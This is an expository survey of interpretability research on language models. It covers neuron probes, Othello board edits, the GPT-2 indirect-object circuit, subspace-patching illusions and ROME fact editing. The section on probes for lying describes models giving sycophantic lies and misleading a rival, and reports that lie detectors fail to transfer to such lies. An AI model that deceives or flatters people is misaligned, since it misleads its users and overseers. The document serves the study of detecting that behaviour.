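Researchers also use probes to look for individual units that carry information about a property. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranks units by the size of the weights a linear probe gives them. Later papers test a ranking by training the same kind of probe on only the top few units and measuring its accuracy.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argue that evaluating a ranking of neurons with the probe that produced it confuses a good ranking with a good probe. The neurons they rank are the 768 entries of a layer's output, not MLP neurons. They tested two kinds of probe on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT, giving each probe its own ranking, the other's ranking, a random ranking and rankings in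 reverse order. In about half of the combinations, one probe with a random or even a reversed ranking could beat the other probe with its supposedly best ranking. One of the two probes was also consistently less selective, so some of its accuracy probably came from memorizing words.

They then changed the highest-ranked units directly, without the probes, moving them from the average for one label towards the average for another. A change succeeded if the network predicted the same word with a different attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". The ranking that usually worked best used no probe. It sorted units by how far their averages differed between labels, and it had usually trailed the others in the probing test. For grammatical number in Spanish at the last layer, it correctly changed 40 per cent of predictions using 80 units, while the ranking from the less selective probe changed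 16 per cent using 140.

Zeroing units would not have revealed this. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the values of 50 units changed 37 per cent of predictions in the right way, while zeroing the same 50 changed none. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 units at that layer could be set to zero without affecting the output. Someone who relied on zeroing might have concluded that BERT did not use them.

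### Editing the board in an Othello model

Probes sometimes find information that a network uses, and the best-known example involves the board game Othello. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, given only as lists of squares such as "E3". It learned to make a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time, although the training data did not state the rules or mention a board.

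Li and colleagues trained MLP probes to predict whether each square of an Othello board was empty, black or white. At the seventh layer the probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent for a random network. They then tested whether the model used this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe predicted a different colour for one square, and repeated the adjustment in each later layer. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's top N moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missing as an error. Judged against the altered board, the model averaged 2.68 errors before the edits and 0.12 after. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

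This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance after removal. Random damage can make a model play badly, but it is very unlikely to make it play exactly the moves that a particular imaginary board allows.

Linear probes for black and white had error rates above 20 per cent, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had failed because of their labels. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Since the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and no fixed direction can stand for black. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. Nanda and colleagues could then edit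 the model's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the residual stream, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A probe's failure can therefore also mislead, if the researcher tests for the wrong property.

The model's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the model does. For positions late in the game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model probably has a shortcut for nearly full boards. Edits to the board representation still worked in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

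An accurate board probe does not prove that a model uses the board information to choose its moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that, in models trained on game moves, the changes that most affected the probe's answer were almost unrelated to those that most affected the next move. When the researchers steered a model into an illegal move, the probe's board tended to match the true position better than the model's move did.

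### Probes for lying

Developers want a probe that detects when a model is lying. The probe can rely on information the model doesn't use, but it must work on lies unlike those it was trained on. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

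Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or about fictional characters, scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues collected these lies by asking the model a science question, asking again while posing as an expert who believed a particular answer, and keeping the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the activations do contain a general direction for truth. A developer who trained only on factual statements would not have found it, and the combined probe might also miss a new kind of lie.

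They also tested whether truth directions affect the model's answers, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. They added the directions to the activations at one layer and measured how much the model favoured the correct answer over a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5 per cent on average, while the general direction, which worked across every kind of lie, lowered them by about 7 per cent. These changes are small, and the questions tested only factual recall.

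Other evidence suggests that detecting a trait and influencing it often require different directions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared directions in Llama 3.1 8B found by training a classifier with directions found by taking the difference between class averages. For deception and for recognizing high-stakes situations, the classifier was better at detection, but the difference between averages was better at changing the model's behaviour. For sycophancy, the results were reversed. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection.

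A probe's direction may mix information the model uses with information it does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the two with a sparse autoencoder, in a model that judges statements true or false. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe shifted the probe's reading but had little effect on the model's answers. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the answers far more. But in one test of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from true to false, so the ablation biased the model towards "false" rather than correcting its mistakes.

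A failure to steer the model can be just as hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly while a model was misleading a rival, but adding small amounts of a truth direction did not consistently change the model's answers. Before steering, the model did not answer the rival truthfully in any trial, so the experiment could not have detected a direction that made it less honest.

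## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and how its tests were judged

Unlike a probing study, which looks for a chosen property inside a network, a circuit study looks for the parts that produce a chosen behavior. The most closely examined circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small nearly always prefers "Mary", the indirect object, to "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced this preference to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They supported each step with interventions, so the later disputes are mostly about how much such interventions can establish.

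### The task and the heads

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the correct name minus its score for the other name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times (e³·⁵⁶) as probable as the other. The correct name got the higher score in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

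Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit carries out a three-step procedure that solves the task: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. At each position, an attention head forms a vector called a query and compares it with a key vector from every position so far. The better the match, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds a weighted sum of value vectors to the residual stream. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

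In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also signal where the first "John" was |
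| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to supply the name if the name movers are ablated |

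### Path patching

Patching a head in the ordinary way changes everything that depends on it, so the result doesn't show which route the effect took. Path patching isolates one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the park, Naomi gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
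2. Run the original again with the sending head's output taken from the copy. Hold every other head at its original output, so that the change cannot travel through them.
3. Save the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original once more, change only that input, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues began with the final output as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then made the queries of the first three heads the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Using the values of the S-inhibition heads as the receiver, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads. Finally, they used the keys of the induction heads and found the previous-token heads.

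They also checked what the heads do by testing whether a name that a head attends to fully appears among the model's top five predictions. It did in over 95 per cent of cases for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on a sentence in which the first two names had changed places but John was still the giver. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured "John". When they kept the positions and randomized the names, the difference fell only to 2.45. The heads apparently signal where the repeated name first appeared more than which name it was. As with the edited Othello boards, the first intervention produced a particular wrong answer and not just a worse score, which makes it hard to dismiss the circuit as a list of heads that happen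 to be fragile.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To put a number on the circuit's faithfulness, let m be the average logit difference. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(0)] / [m(M) − m(0)],

where m(C) is the score of the circuit with everything outside it ablated, m(M) is the score of the full model and m(0) is the score when everything is ablated.

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over sentences that had the same template and three unrelated names. The mean preserves the fact that a name should come next, but not which name. They report m(M) = 3.56 for the full model and a shortfall of 0.46 for the circuit, so m(C) = 3.10. They do not report m(0), the value when every head is mean-ablated, but the logit difference should then average zero because nothing at the last position depends on the names in the sentence. Faithfulness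 is therefore 3.10/3.56 = 0.87, which matches their figure of 87 per cent.

Faithfulness depends on the baseline. Suppose the replacement activations came from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink to John. The fully ablated model would then score about −3.56, and a circuit that still scored 3.10 would have a faithfulness of 6.66/7.12 = 0.94.

The 26 heads also depend on the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left all of these blocks in place and did not explain what they contribute. When the researchers knocked out every MLP block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1.

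A faithful circuit can still miss half of a mechanism. Take the umbrella network with neuron D added as a duplicate of A, so that the score depends on the larger of the two. A circuit that contains A but not D gives the right score of 2 for "rain today". If we then set A to zero in both the circuit and the full network, the circuit's score falls to −2, while the full network still scores 2 because of D. Completeness requires that no such gap appears. For every set K of parts in the circuit,

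|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

should be small.

There are 2²⁶ possible sets, or about 67 million, too many to check easily. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for sets with large gaps by adding heads to K one at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

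The minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary heads. A head v passes if, for some set K of other heads, removing v and K together gives a noticeably different score from removing K alone. Every head passed, but the test was easy to pass because Wang and colleagues could choose a different K for each head and counted a change of 1 per cent of the model's score as enough. For heads 9.0 and 11.9, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.41.

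They also built a simpler circuit with 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so it was the better explanation by faithfulness alone. The completeness test showed that it was incomplete much more easily than for the larger circuit, because removing even random sets of heads or whole groups from both the circuit and the model left large gaps between their scores.

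### Why removing an important head can change little

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads that had contributed little before supplied the name instead. The negative name movers also lowered the logit difference by less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

The backup heads correspond to neuron D in the umbrella network. Path patching identified the name movers because it holds the other heads fixed, so they cannot compensate.

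Researchers can measure compensation by comparing a head's direct effect with the total change when it is ablated. If a head adds 2 to the correct answer's score, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. The network partly compensated for ablating many of the heads in later layers, though a small loss usually remained. Similarly, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when a model recalls facts, ablating one whole attention layer increases the effect of another.

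The reason a network would have this ability is not obvious, since nobody ablates its heads in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that it comes from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

### How the score depends on the ablation

"87 per cent faithful" sounds like a property of the circuit, but it also depends on how researchers test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit while varying the method:

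- Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. Ablating only the connections outside the circuit gave much higher scores. With the token positions also restricted to those in the circuit, the median was well over 100 per cent.
- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with a mean.
- Ablating a head at every position, including those where the circuit uses it, lowered the score.
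- Sentences that name the giver first scored higher than sentences that name the recipient first.

A faithfulness score above 100 per cent means that the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, so the ablation has removed something that normally works against that answer. Such a score is not better than one of 100 per cent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348 per cent, for one circuit in another small model.

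The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues looked at single sentences, the scores varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. These extremes probably come from sentences where the model barely prefers either name. But the spread also shows that a circuit can score well on average while overshooting on some sentences and undershooting on others.

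Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Patching in that connection's activation from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information and breaks the program. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit only if tracking position is part of the task. Similarly, in GPT-2, mean ablation tests how the model selects between two names when the next word should be a name, while zero ablation also tests how it determines that a name should come next.

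This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between faithfulness scores from different papers. It is a weaker objection to the circuit itself, because much of the evidence for the circuit comes from experiments on individual heads rather than the overall score.

### Strict tests and random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two of these came from compiled transformers whose correct circuits are known, and both passed all three of the strict tests. The indirect-object circuit failed all three:

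- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the original model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

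These standards are very demanding. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model scores higher but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every sentence would fail. The minimality test of Shi and colleagues differs from that of Wang and colleagues because it removes one connection from an otherwise intact circuit. Connections to backup heads should look unnecessary under this test, since those heads matter mainly when others are missing. Still, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the circuit's connections with little effect on its faithfulness, so the published circuit seems larger than it needs to be.

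Shi and colleagues then compared the circuit with random ones, a version of the randomized control. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. This is perhaps less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can fail by missing one essential connection. But removing the published circuit also did more damage than removing a random one of the same size. They conclude that the circuits they tested fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

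The removal test also had a problem, because removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when activations were replaced with those from an altered sentence. This did not happen with zero ablation, which sets activations to zero.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test, another circuit that describes a different mechanism might pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks so small that they could list the candidate circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as computing "a or b" and "not both" and requiring both to be true, or computing "a but not b" and "b but not a" and accepting either.

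Méloux and colleagues first found 85 parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. For each part, they then listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations, and found an average of 536.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match by activation patching, checking that the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, some for each algorithm.

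In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

The totals probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. A working circuit and the same circuit with one idle connection count as two, and many interpretations may differ only in a detail. But the two XOR algorithms really are different, and both passed a causal test perfectly, so the test did not decide between them. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very unlike language models. They also mention the pragmatic view that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

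GPT-2 has far too many possible circuits to list, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a second one. They trained a program to select connections that solve the indirect-object task with everything else set to zero, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first result. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both chose the right name every time.

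Their search also found a circuit with three connections that was right 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to the values of head 10.7, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues describe 10.7 as a negative name mover, which works against the correct answer. The test sets the head's queries and keys to zero, so the head presumably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and the score of "Mary" once, which probably explains why "Mary" wins. In the intact model, the head has its usual queries and attends selectively. Getting the right answer from an isolated part is therefore poor evidence of what that part normally does.

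The results also depend on the measure of success. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name scored higher than the wrong one. Using a different search method, they compared circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match the model's whole output. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6 per cent for those that only had to favour the right name and 34 per cent for those that had to match the whole output. A stricter target therefore removes some of the alternative circuits, but far from all of them.

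*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports much more stable results from a search for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 3 4B. Searches on three different samples found circuits that overlapped by 80 to 100 per cent. Random circuits of the same size were 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful. The overlap shows that the method repeatedly finds the same circuit, but it doesn't rule out others, because the search had no penalty for finding the same one again.

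### New sentences and the case for the circuit

A circuit found on one kind of sentence can also be tested on another. If GPT-2 only discarded repeated names, it would have no way to choose when both names are repeated, as in "When John and Mary went to the park, Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". When Wang and colleagues tried sentences like this, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead. The weakness predicted from the circuit was real, but the model still did far better than the three-step procedure would allow.

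Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences:

| Times "Mary" appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model got worse as "Mary" appeared more often, but the circuit did not. In the full model, a second "Mary" triggers the duplicate-token heads, as the second "John" does, and this partly turns attention away from the right answer. The ablation used in the test cut that route. In the original circuit, these heads received information only from the second "John", so the circuit could suppress only "John". Its high score came from the test procedure and did not reflect how the model solves these sentences.

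Yet the same study provides some of the best evidence for the circuit. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads. They had to add only 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third, which brought faithfulness to just under 0.8 in both cases. Most of the heads' roles also carried over, but the three-step summary proved too simple. Head 2.2, for instance, attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

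Defenders can also point to agreement between methods. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) analysed the task with sparse autoencoders and found features that closely match the name-mover, S-inhibition, induction and previous-token heads. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced, for individual sentences and without patching, what causes each head to attend where it does. Their circuits overlapped heavily with those found by patching.

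Both studies also found differences depending on which name comes first. Franco and colleagues report that GPT-2's circuits fall into distinct clusters, in which the same heads can receive different signals. If so, the published circuit may blend two related mechanisms, which would fit Miller and colleagues' finding that its faithfulness depends on the order of the names. It seems well established that these heads move and suppress names in GPT-2, but not that they follow one fixed procedure or that the list of 26 heads is complete.

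Researchers now test new circuits on altered sentences more systematically. *Certified Circuits* (2026) argues that existing search methods generalize poorly to unfamiliar data, and proposes a procedure that adds a guarantee of stability to any of them. In GPT-2 and two kinds of image classifier, circuits with the guarantee were smaller and worked better on unfamiliar data than those without it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuit scored 83 per cent on the original sentences and between 81 and 88 per cent on most altered versions, and it also worked with subjects and verbs that the search had not used. But it failed when an adverb came just before the verb, possibly because the parts that produce the answer work only directly after a noun phrase.

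## Interventions that give misleading answers

In the circuit studies, researchers mostly patched whole heads or the connections between them. If a feature corresponds to a direction in the activations rather than to a whole component, they need to patch only that direction. There are far more directions than components to choose from, and patching some of them produces exactly the predicted output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

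### Patching a single direction

Let v be a direction of length 1, a the activation vector on the destination input and a′ the vector on the source input. Subspace patching along v replaces a with

a + (v·a′ − v·a)v.

The new vector matches the source along v and the destination in every perpendicular direction. Researchers often find v by distributed alignment search (DAS). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes DAS as using gradient descent to learn the rotation of the activations for which patching best produces the outputs that a hypothesis predicts.

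Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. On input x the units have activations (x, 0, x), and the output is h₃ + 2h₂, so the network simply returns x. Unit h₁ has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ could have one, but it is always zero. Now patch from x = 3 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The source activation is (3, 0, 3), so v·a′ = 3/√2.
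2. The destination activation is (1, 0, 1), so v·a = 1/√2.
3. The difference is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1, 0).
4. The patched activation is (2, 1, 1), and the output is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

The output is what the network gives for x = 3, so the patch appears to have worked. But h₃, the only unit that normally carries the input to the output, still has its old value of 1. The patch used information from h₁, which is disconnected from the output, and changed the output through h₂, which is normally dormant. If we instead patch the whole plane by copying the source values of both h₁ and h₂, we get (3, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, even though patching one direction in that plane changed it to 3.

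In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that when one head passes a feature to a later head through the residual stream, the MLP blocks in between will usually contain both directions needed for a misleading result. Because the blocks' activations depend on the stream, some direction that cannot affect the block's output will correlate with the feature. Another direction will write to the stream in the way the later head responds to, even if the block normally doesn't use it.

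### The illusion in GPT-2

To test this, Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect-object task to look for a direction carrying the S-inhibition heads' signal about the position of the repeated name. They searched both the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had given no role in the circuit, and the residual stream just after that layer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured what share of the logit difference each patch removed. A share above 100 per cent means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

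| What they patched | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole MLP block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6 | 54.8 |

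When Makelov and colleagues patched one direction in the MLP block, the model lost nearly half of its preference for the right name, but patching the entire block slightly strengthened it. They then replaced the block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The patch can therefore work even if the block has learned nothing about names.

The same pattern appeared in factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. For a pair of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS found directions in MLP blocks that changed the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole block did almost nothing.

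They also recommend these comparisons as checks. A researcher should patch only the part of the direction that later weights can read, patch the whole component, and see which part of the direction varies between the inputs. Searching in the residual stream is also safer, because information from earlier parts of the model cannot bypass the patch at that position.

### Whether this counts as an illusion

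Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which some of them helped to develop. They apply the first check to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the three-unit network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only the second part from x = 3 into x = 1 moves the output from 1 to 1.4, which is 20 per cent of the full effect, so h₃ fails the check.

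However, this result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues left the second vector at its reduced length, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. When the vector is rescaled to length 1, it moves the output to 3. What remains of the misleading direction after the same treatment also moves the output to 3, because both remainders point along (0, 2, 1), the only direction the output depends on. The check therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network under either scaling. It is more likely to work in GPT-2, where an MLP block's output has 768 dimensions.

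Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that real activations vary along many directions that have no effect through the later weights, so a direction that describes a feature well will often have such a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues accept some of this. They note that rotating the hidden layer of their small network puts the supposedly illusory direction in the place of the faithful one. They also acknowledge that the MLP block might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in nearly every block between two communicating heads.

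The two sides also disagree about the numbers. Wu and colleagues think that switching only 4.2 per cent of answers amounts to finding nothing, since about 85 per cent switched in their own study of a model called Alpaca. The share of the logit difference removed can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the logit difference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with effects of this size could together change the answer.

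Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the factual-recall experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may do no more than return the other prompt's answer. This is a serious weakness of that experiment, but it does not affect the indirect-object result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, intervening in the MLP block switched 4 per cent of answers and intervening in the residual stream switched 70 per cent, almost the same as the original figures. There is therefore little dispute about what happens, and much of the disagreement is about the word "illusion". It would be a mistake to conclude from the 46.7 per cent that the MLP block normally carries the order of the names, because neither paper provides evidence for that.

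### Activations that no input produces

No input to the three-unit network gives the activation (2, 1, 1), because h₂ is always zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that interventions often create such unnatural states. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that patching single neurons will eventually produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes. They also measured shifts away from natural activations caused by interventions that use DAS, sparse autoencoders or patches that add the average difference between two classes.

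An unnatural activation does not always invalidate a test. If the claim is only about the output, a change that all later computations ignore is harmless. Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful change in a small network that separates class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B input makes the network answer A. But the whole effect comes through a neuron that is inactive on every natural input of either class, so the test does not show how the network normally recognizes A. In an extended version of the network, the same patched activation leads to answer A in some contexts and to a third class in others.

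The researchers recommend reporting how far patched activations are from natural ones and repeating the intervention in different contexts. They also tried training distributed alignment search (DAS) to keep its patched activations close to natural ones. On artificial data, alignments that kept them closer worked better on groups of classes they had not been trained on. This lowers the risk of a misleading answer but doesn't remove it, since even a small change can activate a silent neuron.

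### Finding a fact and editing it

Interventions can also mislead when a correct answer to one question is taken as the answer to another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a language model stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, has three runs:

1. Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
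2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at this token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

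They tested the idea with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the block's average neuron activation at the end of "Space Needle", and the new value v is an output that makes the model say "Paris". ROME then changes the matrix to

W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk)/((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

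The new matrix returns exactly v for the key k. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. On a test with 10,000 statements, ROME raised the share of target answers from 22.2 to 99.8 per cent. Ordinary retraining of one layer reached 99.6 per cent, so success on the edited statement is weak evidence for the theory behind ROME.

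Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that editors usually change. The edits worked anyway. Hase and colleagues scored an edit as

(p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. ROME averaged 99 per cent at layer 6, its usual layer, and more than 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between an edit's score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8.

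Those percentages probably make tracing look slightly worse than it is. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7 per cent may come from the poor results in the last layer. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact, so edits could be expected to work in many places. Still, someone who used tracing to choose a layer for each fact would have gained nothing.

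Tracing and editing can disagree because they measure different things. Tracing measures whether an activation carries enough information to restore an answer after the subject has been obscured, while editing measures whether new weights can write something into the residual stream that overrides the old answer. A block can override the old answer even if it never supplied the old fact. When Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing, by obscuring the subject and asking for the true answer, tracing results predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

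The dormant routes found by Makelov and colleagues suggest how an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the model stored the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found that ROME edits had almost the same effect as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, its edit score fell below 0.001. An editing method can acceptably use a dormant route, since its purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit does not show where the old fact was.

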